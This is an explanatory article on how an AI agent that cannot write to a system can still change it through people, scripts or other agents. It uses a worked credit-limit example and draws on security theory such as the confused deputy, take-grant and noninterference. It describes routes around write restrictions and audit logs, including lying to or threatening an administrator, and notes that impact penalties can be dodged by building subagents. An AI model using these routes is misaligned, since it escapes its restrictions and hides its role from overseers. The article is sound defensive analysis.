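# State changes an AI agent causes through people and other agents

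## What it means to change a state through someone else

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works towards a goal step by step. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats this loop as the feature that separates an agent from a single prompt. Agents act through tools, which are functions the model can call to do things like look up an order, send an email or edit a file. The organisation that deploys an agent chooses its tools, and an obvious precaution is to let the agent read a sensitive system but not change it.

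An agent that cannot change a system itself can often still message a person or another program that can, and the message may lead to the change that the precaution was meant to prevent.

### The terms

The *state* of a system is the set of values it holds at a given moment. For a customer database these include each customer's address, balance and credit limit. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts tools by how they affect state. A "pure" tool computes from its inputs without reading or changing state, and a "read" tool reads state without changing it. A "write" tool makes a change that someone can correct later, while a "destructive" tool makes a change that nobody can undo.

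A *direct write* is a change to a system's state that the agent makes by its own command or tool call, whether or not anyone can undo it. A *write restriction* is a software-enforced rule that blocks some direct writes. A simple example is a read-only database account.

An *indirect change* is a state change that a person, another agent or an automated process carries out because of what the first agent said or sent. Whoever or whatever carries it out is the *intermediary*. If an agent suggests at noon that an administrator raise a customer's limit, but the administrator had already decided to raise it that afternoon, the raise is not an indirect change, because the agent's message did not cause it.

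An *effect specification* states which parts of the world's state an agent may change, and how. It covers outcomes, whereas a write restriction covers commands. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) contains the closest proposal in recent work on access control. Its "effect contracts" would list, for each tool operation, the resources it may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make to external systems. Software could then compare that list with the approved policy before the call runs.

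One act can fall under two of these terms at once. Filing a ticket creates a record in the ticket system, so it is a direct write there. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which evaluates agents by their side effects, also treats it as one. Its rules require explicit authorisation for every ticket write, even a comment, although they let an agent mark an email as read while replying to it. If the ticket then leads someone to edit the customer database, filing it has also caused an indirect change in a different system. Any description of an agent as "read-only" therefore needs to name the system.

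*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of about 177,000 agent tools, observes that agents with only sensor-style tools have limited "direct impact". This observation doesn't cover their indirect impact. Security researchers make a related distinction between permission, which is what an agent may do or invoke directly, and authority, which is every effect it can bring about, including through others.

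### One credit limit, three routes

In an invented example, a wholesale company runs an assistant agent that answers questions from customers and staff. The assistant may read the customer database and send messages, including tickets and requests to other agents, but it may not write to the database. The company restricts it this way so that no credit limit changes solely because the assistant says it should.

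Three others can write to the database: a human administrator, a script that applies routine account changes from the ticket queue, and a deployment agent. The deployment agent is a second AI agent that releases software updates and runs the related data corrections. Customer 4471 has a credit limit of 10,000 and wants 50,000.

The database keeps an access log. AU-3, a control from the US standards institute NIST, is a widely used standard for such records. As restated in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, it requires each record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals or entities associated with it. The last item could in principle cover whoever asked for the change, but a database normally identifies only the account that ran the command.

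The assistant writes to the administrator that customer 4471 is about to move to a competitor and has a payment record that justifies a higher limit. The message is fluent and the administrator is busy, so she opens the database under her own account and enters the new limit. The log records her name, the time, the old and new values, and that the change succeeded. The change looks like an ordinary decision by an authorised employee, and nothing in the log points to the assistant's message in the mail system.

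Security practitioners have described this pattern. OWASP, an open-source security community, announced its *Top 10 Risks and Mitigations for Agentic AI Security* in December 2025. *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*, a summary of OWASP's concerns by the software vendor Auth0, describes the agent as an untraceable "bad influence" that gets a human to perform the final, audited action. SecureFlag, another vendor, adds that the agent's role is hard to detect later because the logs show that the user approved the action. Neither vendor measures how often this happens, but the mechanism they describe explains why human sign-off is not enough by itself. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating human approval as one more fallible step in the agent's path.

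An AI assistant files a ticket in the category "account maintenance" with the text "raise credit limit, customer 4471, to 50,000". A script picks up every ticket in that category whose fields are complete and makes the requested change through a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. The database log attributes the change to the service account, so an auditor would take it for routine automation. The ticket system does list the assistant as the ticket's author, but the auditor can easily trace the change back to that ticket only if the company built the script to copy the ticket number into the database entry.

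Some products on the market already handle help-desk tickets without a human. Reid and colleagues mention agents such as Moveworks, which classify tickets, route them to teams, and resolve common requests such as password resets and access provisioning on their own.

An assistant instructs a deployment agent to include a data correction in tonight's release and supplies the new value. The deployment agent runs the correction with its own credentials. The log shows the deployment agent making the kind of change it makes every night during a release.

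*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, which uses a third-party component to call an external service. The log records Agent B's call but not that Agent A started the task, so a reader can see who made the call but can't trace responsibility back to Agent A. Platform permissions make the problem worse. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) points out that organisations grant permissions by role and rarely revise them, while they assign work by task and may change assignments hourly. An agent can therefore have permission to alter a record that nobody assigned to it, and the log will show the change as the agent's own sanctioned action.

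| Route | Account in the database log | What the change appears to be | Where a trace of the assistant remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | The administrator's own | An employee's decision | Mail system |
| Ticket queue | The script's service account | Routine automation | Ticket system, as author of the ticket |
| Deployment agent | The deployment agent's own | Part of a release | Messages between the agents, if the company keeps them |

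Better logs would narrow the gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks who is accountable when one agent asks another to delete a file, and recommends logging the calling agent's identity, the task description, the authorisation token, the time and the outcome of every such exchange. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework, goes further by separately recording who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it and under whose authority. It also warns against summaries such as "the agent decided X", which hide whether the decision was delegated or autonomous. These measures work better for the deployment agent than for the administrator, who may have read the assistant's message an hour earlier and may not remember it as the reason for what she did.

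### Why a check on the assistant's own calls passes

Suppose the company reviews every call the assistant made. It finds that the assistant read customer 4471's record and then sent an email, filed a ticket or instructed another agent. None of these calls writes to the customer database, so a check for such writes passes on all three routes, even though the customer's credit limit goes from 10,000 to 50,000 each time.

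The check worked correctly, and the assistant did not steal a password or exploit a software flaw. But the check only showed whether the assistant had written to the database, and the company wanted to know whether the assistant had got the limit changed.

Rewriting the rule as an effect specification can leave the same gap, depending on the wording. "The assistant's calls shall leave credit limits as they are" is satisfied on all three routes if one looks only at what each call does when it runs. "No credit limit shall change on the assistant's word alone" is violated on all three, provided the administrator accepted the message without checking it. But to apply this broader wording, the company needs to observe the database, the intermediary and the link between them, none of which is visible to a monitor attached to the assistant.

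Zhou and Zhang put the general requirement in a formula. Let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it, and E(M(P)) the effects that those controls allow. Let α translate these effects into the policy's own vocabulary, and let ⟦P⟧ stand for everything the policy permits. The implementation respects the policy when

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧,

that is, when every effect the controls leave possible is one the policy permits. For the credit limit, everything turns on what goes into E. If E contains only the immediate results of the assistant's calls, the condition holds. If it also contains what the administrator, the script and the deployment agent may do in response, the condition fails. Zhou and Zhang favour the wide reading where software is concerned: they note that one action may trigger effects across tools, delegated agents and external services. They also attach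 conditions to any mechanical check of the formula, among them that no effect escapes through a channel the controls do not cover. A conversation with a colleague who has database access looks very much like such a channel.

*Cordon* (2026), a system for controlling agents' side effects, offers another way to see what the check leaves out. It assigns each side effect s a dependency set, Dep(s) = {e : e ⇝* s}, which contains every earlier event e whose information or state influenced s, directly or through a chain of other events. On every route, the assistant's message is in the dependency set of the credit-limit change. But the set also contains the customer's original complaint and the database read that supplied the payment history, so membership alone does not make an event the one to blame.

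Blocking tools by name has a simpler version of the same problem. For each kind of effect, *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) removed every tool in one agent's inventory that declared that effect, except the shell, the command line through which an agent can run other programs. The agent could still change the code repository through the shell. The agent itself classified the tools from their descriptions, so the result is an illustration and not an audit. The paper also found that a tool for starting another agent *with the same tools* adds nothing to what the first agent can reach. The deployment agent matters in the credit-limit example because its permissions differ from the assistant's.

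### Judged requests, unjudged requests, and deception or threat

The walk-through leaves out how the request came to succeed, which the evidence on this subject has to take into account. Three quite different situations can end in the same log entry.

In the first case, the assistant makes a legitimate request and the intermediary judges it on its merits. The assistant sends the customer's accounts and asks whether a higher limit is justified. The administrator, who feels free to refuse, compares them with the company's credit policy and agrees. The limit changed because of what the assistant sent, so the change is indirect, but the restriction served its purpose because someone else decided on the assistant's proposal. If the decision turns out badly, the company should look at the administrator's judgement or at the credit policy.

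An assistant can also cause a wrong change through an honest request that nobody evaluates. Suppose a customer's email merely asks what a credit limit of 50,000 would involve, and the assistant misreads it as a request for that limit and files a ticket. The script checks that the fields are complete and applies the change. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney and the chatbot passes an accurate but incomplete request to a booking agent. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class fare from the wrong airport. No one lied in either case, so a test for lies would catch neither error. In Reid and colleagues' improved version, the request is a form with a field for each detail, and the booking agent stops when it finds the departure airport and cabin class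 empty. This fixes the problem of missing information, but it would not stop the credit-limit ticket, which is complete.

*EAIR* (2026) reports 90 trial runs across ten models in which a specialist agent received an internal request touching protected data in human resources, finance or security. The specialist had a channel for asking about authorisation but used it in only six runs. None of its eight questions concerned who the requester was or what that requester was entitled to receive. The configuration was deliberately weak, since the specialist was framed to trust its internal peer and given completeness as its objective. The runs also involved a cover story and tested disclosure rather than writes. They are evidence that an intermediary may fail to exercise judgement, but they provide little evidence about how it handles honest requests.

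In the remaining case, the request works by deception or threat. The assistant falsely tells the administrator that the finance director has approved the new limit, or threatens to report the deployment agent as failing unless the correction goes out tonight. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as introducing false inputs into the factual premises on which the target acts, and coercion as changing the target's incentives by threatening and imposing costs. On this account, an AI agent can be coerced even if it cannot suffer, as long as it depends on things such as completing its task, keeping its tools or scoring well on a performance measure.

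Persuasion can fall under more than one of these situations. Smith and colleagues use the word for cases where arguments or framings, without lies or threats, lead the target to prefer the requested action, and they count both rational argument and social pressure as techniques. An administrator who weighs a good argument against the credit policy has judged the request, but one who gives in to a run of polite, truthful, insistent messages without opening the file has not. If the results of an experiment say only that an agent "persuaded" its target, readers can't tell which of the two happened. The database log would not help them, because it would contain the same line in both cases.

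Useful agents are also meant to ask others to act. Smith and colleagues note that influence between agents is often benign or even desirable, as when agents negotiate a mutually beneficial outcome or correct each other's mistakes. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that deliberately connected systems of agents were still rare, but that commercial coding agents already start worker agents and hand them parts of a task. The wholesale company gave its assistant access to the ticket queue so that a customer with good grounds for a higher limit could get the request to someone who can grant it. If the company stopped the assistant from sending messages and filing tickets, it would close all three routes, and the customer would have to telephone.

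## What computer security has proved about acting through others

Computer security researchers have studied the wholesale company's problem since the 1970s, with ordinary programs and users in place of AI agents. They asked what a program can bring about when it isn't allowed to access a resource itself but can communicate with programs that are. They found exact answers to parts of this question, but those answers rest on assumptions about the intermediary that matter a great deal when it is a person or a language model.

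### Permission and authority

Authority, unlike permission, includes effects caused through others. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro give the example of Alice, who may read a password file, and Bob, who may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, she acts as his proxy, and Bob has authority to read the file without permission to do so. Nobody has broken a rule, because Alice may read the file and may talk to Bob.

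The security researcher Alan Karp gave a plainer example in *Permity*, a mailing-list thread that Nicol (2026) started. Only a web server and its administrator may read the file that holds the text of a website's home page. When a visitor requests the page, the server reads the file with its own permission and sends back the contents. The visitor therefore has the authority to see what is in the file without the permission to read it. Someone who looked only at the permissions might wrongly conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets. Karp also gave an example that involves writing data. If A may call a service that updates a database in response, A has the authority to make that update without the permission to make it. The assistant and the ticket script are related in the same way as A and the service.

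The word "authority" misleads people because it sounds like "authorised". Nicol took permission to mean the effects that a policy allows someone to cause. Karp objected that permission is only the ability to invoke something, while authority is what the invocation brings about. Another participant, Matt Rice, would have preferred the word "ability". In the technical sense, the assistant has authority over credit limits if it can get them changed, even if the company never wanted that.

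Karp added that authority can change while permission stays the same, because authority depends on how the invoked program behaves. Suppose the company edits the ticket script so that it rejects any limit above 15,000. The table of permissions is unchanged, but the assistant can no longer use the queue to get customer 4471 a limit of 50,000.

Miller and Shapiro derive two kinds of estimate from this. An *arrangement-only* bound uses nothing but the pattern of who may access what, and allows for every program doing anything its permissions let it do. The result is either a "no" that one can rely on or a "maybe". A *partially behavioural* bound also uses knowledge of what some of the programs do, and can turn a "maybe" into a "no". In symbols, if Auth(A) is the set of effects that A can really cause,

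Auth(A) ⊆ Auth_behavioural(A) ⊆ Auth_arrangement(A).

With the edited script, "4471 gets 50,000 through the queue" is in the largest set but not the middle one. Miller and Shapiro complain that formal security research spent thirty years on arrangement-only bounds, which treat every program as hostile. Researchers therefore "proved" that certain policies were impossible to enforce, although programmers had already enforced them with small trusted programs.

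Their definitions were informal. In *Permission and Authority Revisited*, Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) restate permission and authority in a small object-oriented calculus, a stripped-down programming language in which every step is defined mathematically. They distinguish current from eventual bounds, and topological from behavioural ones, and work out how the definitions relate. A topological bound depends on which objects hold references to which others, whereas a behavioural bound also takes the objects' code into account. The distinction between current and eventual bounds matters for the assistant, because an agent without write permission today may acquire it tomorrow. This precision requires every party in the calculus to have code, and the administrator has none.

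### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the best-known case of authority without permission. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and a user could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's programmers had also adapted the compiler to record statistics in a file called STAT in the same directory. To let it write there, they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

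One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a fault in each. The compiler could refuse to write files outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users may have legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one arrived. The output code was correct when the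 programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody else granted the licence. Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler specify whether it was using its own licence or the user's rights, but some applications soon needed more than two such "hats". By Hardy's last count, the conditions under which a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

He traces the trouble to a compiler that had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. His remedy is the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user who may not write to BILL would have no such capability to give. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two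 names, so the program needs permission to open any file the user might name. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's shell opens both files first and passes only those two to the program, which needs no access to any others.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro define a deputy as a program that must manage authorities from several sources. They argue that if a name always travels with the permission to use what it names, nobody can trick a deputy merely by naming a resource that is off limits to them. They make a weaker claim for systems that only let a deputy tell its permissions apart, because the deputy must still use each permission for its proper purpose and may use the wrong one if it tries them all.

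The ticket script is the kind of deputy Hardy described. The assistant supplies a customer number and a value, and the script uses its own permission to change the limit. If every ticket had to carry a capability to change the limit, the assistant's ticket would fail because the assistant has no such capability. But tickets with excellent grounds for a higher limit would fail too, and the company opened the queue for those requests. An administrator with the right to raise limits would again have to look at the ticket and add the missing capability.

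Recent papers define the confused deputy formally for AI agents. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, uses four conditions. Let U be the requester, D the deputy, and (o, r) the privilege of performing operation o on resource r. A confused deputy occurs when

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the requester lacks the privilege;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
3. U sends D a request; and
4. D performs o on r as a consequence of the request.

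All four conditions hold for the assistant and the script. They also hold for the assistant and the administrator, even if she has compared the customer's accounts with the credit policy and found the raise justified. Taken literally, the definition makes every employee who acts on a colleague's sound request a confused deputy. Gallo makes this avoidable by allowing a principal's privileges to include operations it is entitled to cause, as well as those it may perform. The company could record that the assistant is entitled to cause any raise that passes a credit check, and condition 1 would then fail for those raises. But the company would first have to write an effect specification, which states the changes the assistant may cause through others.

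Siu, He and colleagues (2026) describe the same mismatch in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* and add a standard of conduct. In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent is allowed to query the personnel database but the employee is not, so under their standard the agent should act with the employee's permissions and refuse. This is the right result for salaries, but the same standard would give the wrong result for the administrator, whose job is to use a permission that the people who write to her lack.

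### The take-grant model

A definition can classify one request at a time. Researchers developed the take-grant model to find out what is possible across a whole system, which the model represents as a graph. In *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, Bishop and Snyder (1979) describe the graph's two kinds of vertices: *subjects*, which are active, like users, and *objects*, which are passive, like files. An arrow from x to y shows the rights x has over y: read (r), write (w), take (t) and grant (g).

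Four rules, which Bishop and Snyder call *de jure*, change who holds which rights. In each of them x must be a subject.

- **Take.** If x has t over y, and y has some right over z, then x can acquire that right over z.
- **Grant.** If x has g over y, and x has some right over z, then x can give that right to y.
- **Create.** x can make a new vertex and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove.** x can delete rights that it holds over y.

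The credit-limit example makes a small graph. The subjects are the assistant A, the administrator H, the script S and the deployment agent D. The objects are the mailbox M, the ticket queue Q and the credit limit L. The arrows are:

- A –r→ L, since the assistant may read the limit;
- A –w→ M, H –r→ M and H –w→ L for the administrator's route;
- A –w→ Q, S –r→ Q and S –w→ L for the ticket route; and
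- A –w→ D and D –w→ L for the deployment agent, which the assistant messages directly.

Nobody in this graph holds t or g. The assistant can create files of its own, but no sequence of the four rules gives it w over L. The company could therefore prove that the write restriction is sound.

Small changes to the graph would invalidate that proof. If the script's password were in a configuration file that the assistant could read, the assistant would in effect have t over S, and one use of the take rule would give it direct write access to L (A –w→ L). If the administrator could also assign roles, she would have g over the assistant, and a persuasive message might lead her to give it write permission instead of changing the limit herself.

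Bishop and Snyder pointed out that the de jure rules don't cover information that moves without any change in rights. In their example, Baker is not allowed to read File 3 but shares a mailbox with Charlie, who is. Charlie copies the file into the mailbox and Baker reads the copy. This falls short of permission to read File 3, because Charlie might copy it inaccurately and later updates will not reach Baker. To represent such transfers, they added four *de facto* rules, called post, pass, spy and find. Each adds a dashed arrow, which marks a possible flow of information but grants no rights.

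They wrote these rules for reading, and then showed that exchanging r and w throughout gives a matching set for writing, with the same theorems. The credit limit needs the write versions:

| Rule, write version | Arrows it needs | Vertices that must be subjects | Dashed arrow it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | x writes to y, z reads y | x and z | x writes to z |
| Pass | y reads x, y writes to z | y | x writes to z |
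| Spy | x writes to y, y writes to z | x and y | x writes to z |
| Find | y reads x, z reads y | y and z | x writes to z |

On the administrator's route, the assistant writes to the mailbox and the administrator reads it, so the post rule adds a dashed arrow from A to H. The administrator can write to the limit, so the spy rule adds a dashed arrow from A to L. The ticket route takes the same two steps, with Q in place of the mailbox and S in place of the administrator. The deployment agent's route needs only the spy rule, because the assistant writes to that agent directly. A single graph thus supports proofs both that the assistant can never acquire the right to write to the limit and that it can influence the limit by three routes.

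The order of the steps matters. If we start from the other end, the pass rule adds a dashed arrow from the mailbox to the limit, because the administrator reads one and writes to the other. But the spy rule cannot then connect the assistant to the limit through the mailbox, because a mailbox is not a subject. Bishop and Snyder imposed this condition so that any transfer that needs an agent has one. They proved that information can flow between two vertices exactly when they are joined by a path on which each step can be performed by some subject. Two passive objects in a row block the path. For example, if tickets went into an archive, and the script read a separate file that nobody filled from the archive, the ticket route would be blocked.

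A dashed arrow from A to L means that something the assistant sends may affect the limit. It doesn't mean that the assistant chooses the number, since the administrator might read the message and enter 20,000. Bishop and Snyder assume perfect cooperation throughout, which they call prudent but perhaps unrealistic.

Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, asked how many subjects must actively take part for a right to reach a new holder. He gave each subject an "access set" containing itself and the vertices it can take rights from or grant rights to, directly or through a chain of take rights. He joined two subjects with a line if their sets overlap in a way that lets a right pass between them. The minimum number of subjects that must take part is the number on the shortest path through this "conspiracy graph". In the credit-limit graph, no such path exists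 because the write permission cannot move. If the assistant can read the script's password, the number is one because the assistant needs nobody's help.

*Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop) extended the count of actors needed from rights to information. By that count, each of the three routes needs two actors, the assistant and one intermediary. Bishop's later paper, *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1996), used such results to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft of information on a network. A company investigating a suspicious credit limit could use the graph in the same way, to list the people and programs worth examining.

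The number of participants is a weak measure of how likely a transfer is. Bishop and Snyder suggested it might work because many collaborators are harder to enlist than a few. But in the credit-limit example, the script and the administrator each count as one participant, even though the script carries out every complete ticket and the administrator can refuse.

### What software can check in advance

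Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman published the best-known negative result in this field in 1976. In their very general model, commands test for certain rights and then add or delete others. The "safety question" is whether a particular right can ever appear in a place where it was absent. They proved this question undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every starting arrangement and set of commands. According to Snyder, researchers responded by developing the take-grant model to study the question for one particular set of rules.

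The result shows that safety is undecidable for some sets of rules, and that such sets are easy to design. Miller and Shapiro warn that people often misread it as a proof that nobody can ever decide safety. Bishop reviews which kinds of systems are decidable. If each command makes only one elementary change, an algorithm can decide safety. If commands can make several changes, the question remains undecidable even when nobody can delete a right, a subject or an object and each command tests only two conditions. If each command in such a deletion-free system tests a single condition, the question becomes decidable again. For take-grant, an algorithm answers it in time proportional to the size of the graph, although subjects may create any number of new objects.

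The wholesale company's rules for changing permissions therefore deserve as much care as the permissions themselves. If administrators and agents could add commands with arbitrary conditions, no general method could determine whether the assistant would one day obtain write permission. If the rules stay as simple as those in the take-grant model, software can determine this quickly. Bishop and Snyder's test for information flow also runs in linear time, so the company could check for possible indirect changes every night.

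But the undecidability result concerns the spread of rights and does not explain why indirect changes are hard to control. On the credit-limit graph, the check finishes immediately and finds that the assistant can influence the limit. It would find the same for almost any agent that can message someone with write access, and the company accepted that influence when it gave the assistant a mailbox. The check is more useful when it finds no path. If the graph has no path from the assistant to the payroll database, the company can focus on other systems.

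To learn more about the paths that do exist, the company has to know how the intermediaries behave. A different undecidability result, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, applies here. No algorithm can predict for every possible program whether it will ever write a given value. But a programmer can still read a short ticket script and see what it does with a request for 50,000.

### Noninterference

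Another approach ignores permissions and compares outcomes. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982, in *Security Policies and Security Models*, under the name *noninterference*. Take any history h of actions in a system, and let purge_A(h) be the same history with all of A's actions deleted. Then A does not interfere with the credit limit L if, for every h,

L after h = L after purge_A(h).

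Suppose the assistant files a ticket, and the script runs and raises the limit to 50,000. Without the ticket, the script has nothing to process and the limit stays at 10,000. Because the results differ, the assistant interferes with the limit, whichever account appears in the database log.

The administrator's route is less straightforward because the result depends on whether the model of the system includes her. If it doesn't, the history lists her commands as separate inputs. Deleting the assistant's email then leaves her command "set limit to 50,000" in place, so the limit is the same with or without the email. The system passes the test even though she would never have typed the command if she hadn't received it. The test can detect her part in the change only if the model includes how she reacts to each message. A proof of noninterference for the software alone therefore doesn't cover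 changes that the assistant causes through the company's staff.

Strict noninterference is too restrictive once the model includes the administrator. A ⇝ H means that the policy allows A to influence H. Under a transitive policy, A ⇝ H and H ⇝ L imply A ⇝ L. The company wants to forbid A ⇝ L but cannot forbid H ⇝ L, because setting credit limits is the administrator's job, so it has to forbid A ⇝ H. Then nothing the assistant sends may affect what the administrator sees, which rules out a note that a customer's telephone number is wrong as well as a plea for more credit. For the same reason, the assistant may not influence the script or the deployment agent. Bishop makes a similar point about complete isolation between subjects, which he considers effective against hidden channels but far too restrictive in most cases.

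*Intransitive* noninterference relaxes the requirement. John Rushby gave it a widely used formal treatment in 1992. The policy may allow A ⇝ H and H ⇝ L while forbidding A ⇝ L, so that the assistant may influence the limit only through the administrator. The purge now keeps an action of the assistant if a permitted intermediary later acts in a way that could pass on the action's influence, and deletes it otherwise. If the assistant sends a message and the administrator later sets the limit, the message stays in the history. If she does nothing after the message arrives, the purge deletes it, and the limit must be the same without it.

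This property fits the company's intention much better, but the system satisfies it whether the administrator studies the accounts for an hour or copies the assistant's number into the database without reading it. The system would satisfy it even if the company named the script as the permitted intermediary and every complete ticket went through. Intransitive noninterference is typically used for a device that encrypts secret data before the data reach a public network. Engineers prove that everything passes through the device, and then verify separately that the device encrypts. The company has proof that everything passes through the administrator, but no separate verification of what she does with it.

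### When the intermediary is a person or a language model

Proofs that an indirect change is impossible carry over best to people and language models. If no path leads from the assistant to anyone with write access, a gullible administrator or an unpredictable model cannot create one, because the proof allows for everyone's full cooperation. But the proof holds only if the graph contains every channel. Miller and Shapiro set aside covert and side channels, which are routes that a system's rules do not recognise as communication. With people, even the ordinary channels are hard to list. The assistant may tell a sales representative about customer 4471, and the representative may mention it to the administrator at lunch. The path from the assistant to the administrator through the representative appears only if the graph includes the representative.

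Proofs that a change is possible also apply to AI agents, but a company learns little from them. They show that the limit would change if the intermediary cooperated, and the company wants to know how often a real administrator or deployment agent would cooperate.

A behavioural bound would help with that question, but it needs a description of the intermediary that is certain to be true. For the script, the code is such a description. The company's credit policy sets out what the administrator ought to do, which is no guarantee of what she does on a busy afternoon. For a language model, Siu and colleagues write the agent's next action as a random draw,

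a_t ~ f(· | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t),

where f is the model, p the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} the record of earlier steps and M_t the agent's memory. The company can send the deployment agent a thousand requests and count how many it carries out. This gives an estimate for requests of that kind, but it can't rule out that a differently worded request will succeed. What remains provable is the arrangement-only bound, under which the deployment agent may do anything its account permits. Karp's observation about changing behaviour also has an uncomfortable consequence here. If a vendor replaces the model inside the deployment agent, the assistant's authority over credit limits may grow overnight without a single change to anyone's permissions.

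Hardy's remedy is also less effective for language models. It works for a compiler because a programmer can write code that uses one capability for statistics and another for the user's output. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the assistant's message as text in the same context, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will treat them differently. Siu and colleagues face this problem when checking whether an agent acted on an instruction from a legitimate source. Their check relies on an "oracle function", an idealised component that identifies which inputs the agent followed as instructions. They acknowledge that this information has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network, and that a perfect implementation may not exist. Gallo's fourth condition, that the deputy acted "as a consequence of" the request, raises the same difficulty.

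One part of the older work applies well to AI agents. Miller and Shapiro report that simple programs limited the rights of arbitrarily complex, untrusted ones in real systems. The company could take away the deployment agent's write permission and let it call a short program that raises a customer's limit by at most 10 per cent. A programmer can verify that program, and the bound on each raise holds whatever the assistant writes and however the model responds. The programmer would still have to account for repeated calls, because seventeen successive raises of 10 per cent would take customer 4471 from 10,000 to just over 50,000. Adding a yearly cap would give the company a guarantee against large changes by that route. A customer with good grounds for 50,000 would then need someone to make an exception, and that person would again be an intermediary whose behaviour nobody has specified.

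## How to count a change that another person or agent carries out

A rule about the assistant's own commands doesn't cover a credit limit that someone else changes at its request. A rule about outcomes does, but it also covers many changes that nobody objects to. Suppose a customer asks how the company sets credit limits, and the assistant correctly answers that two years of prompt payment can justify a higher one. The customer then calls the administrator and sends her his accounts, and she raises his limit. He wouldn't have called without the answer. Under the rule "no credit limit shall change because of anything the assistant sends", the assistant broke the rule by answering his question. It could have complied only by not telling him the credit policy.

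AI safety researchers have faced the same choice with impact measures, which penalise an agent according to how much it changes the world. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such measures, describes some as "indexical" because they depend on what the agent itself can do. One of them, attainable utility, penalises an agent for any change in its own ability to achieve a list of other goals. The agent can avoid the penalty by building a second agent, or subagent, that shares its main goal, and then doing nothing. Its own abilities stay roughly the same, so the penalty stays low while the subagent gains as much power as the goal requires. An agent that instructs an existing agent could avoid the penalty in the same way. This method fails if building the subagent already incurs a large penalty. It also matters less for measures that compare states of the world, because these count a change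 whoever made it. An agent with no subagents may still work through people. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents a design that suppresses the building of a subagent that nobody can stop, but also gives the agent a weak incentive to lobby.

### The difference a message makes

To find out how much a message contributed, one can ask how likely the change would have been without it. Let C be the event that the administrator raises customer 4471's limit to 50,000 within a week, and let m be the assistant's message. The effect of m is

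Δ(m) = P(C | do(m)) − P(C | do(no message)).

The notation do(m), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets the message to m and leaves everything else unchanged. The company can't simply compare customers the assistant wrote about with customers it didn't, because the assistant may write mostly about customers with good accounts, whose limits the administrator would raise more often anyway.

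The percentages below are invented. With no message, the chance that the limit is raised is 2 per cent. If the assistant sends an accurate summary of the customer's accounts, the chance is 30 per cent, so Δ is 28 percentage points. If it falsely claims that the finance director has approved the new limit, the chance is 70 per cent and Δ is 68 points. Noninterference can only be used to tell that both messages make some difference, whereas Δ shows that the lie makes a much larger one.

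The company might therefore set a threshold and forbid any message whose effect exceeds it. Two further cases show why this fails.

| Message | Chance without it | Chance with it | Δ | Threshold of 20 points | Threshold of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary for customer 4471 | 2% | 30% | 28 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| False claim of approval for customer 4471 | 2% | 70% | 68 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
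| The same false claim, sent to a suspicious administrator | 2% | 15% | 13 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Accurate summary for a customer with outstanding accounts | 5% | 90% | 85 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The company would need a threshold of at least 85 points to allow the accurate summary for the outstanding customer, but that would also allow both lies. It would need a threshold below 13 points to forbid the lie to the suspicious administrator, but that would also forbid both accurate summaries. No threshold separates the honest messages from the dishonest ones, because the size of an effect depends on the strength of the case and the reader's caution as well as the sender's honesty.

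A threshold for each message also encourages repeated messages. Ten reminders that each add 5 points would raise the chance from 2 to 52 per cent, but each would stay below a 20-point threshold. The company could apply the threshold to all the assistant's messages together, but it would still have to consider how serious the possible change is. A message that adds 5 points to the chance that someone deletes the whole customer database is far worse than one that adds 28 points to the chance of a credit raise.

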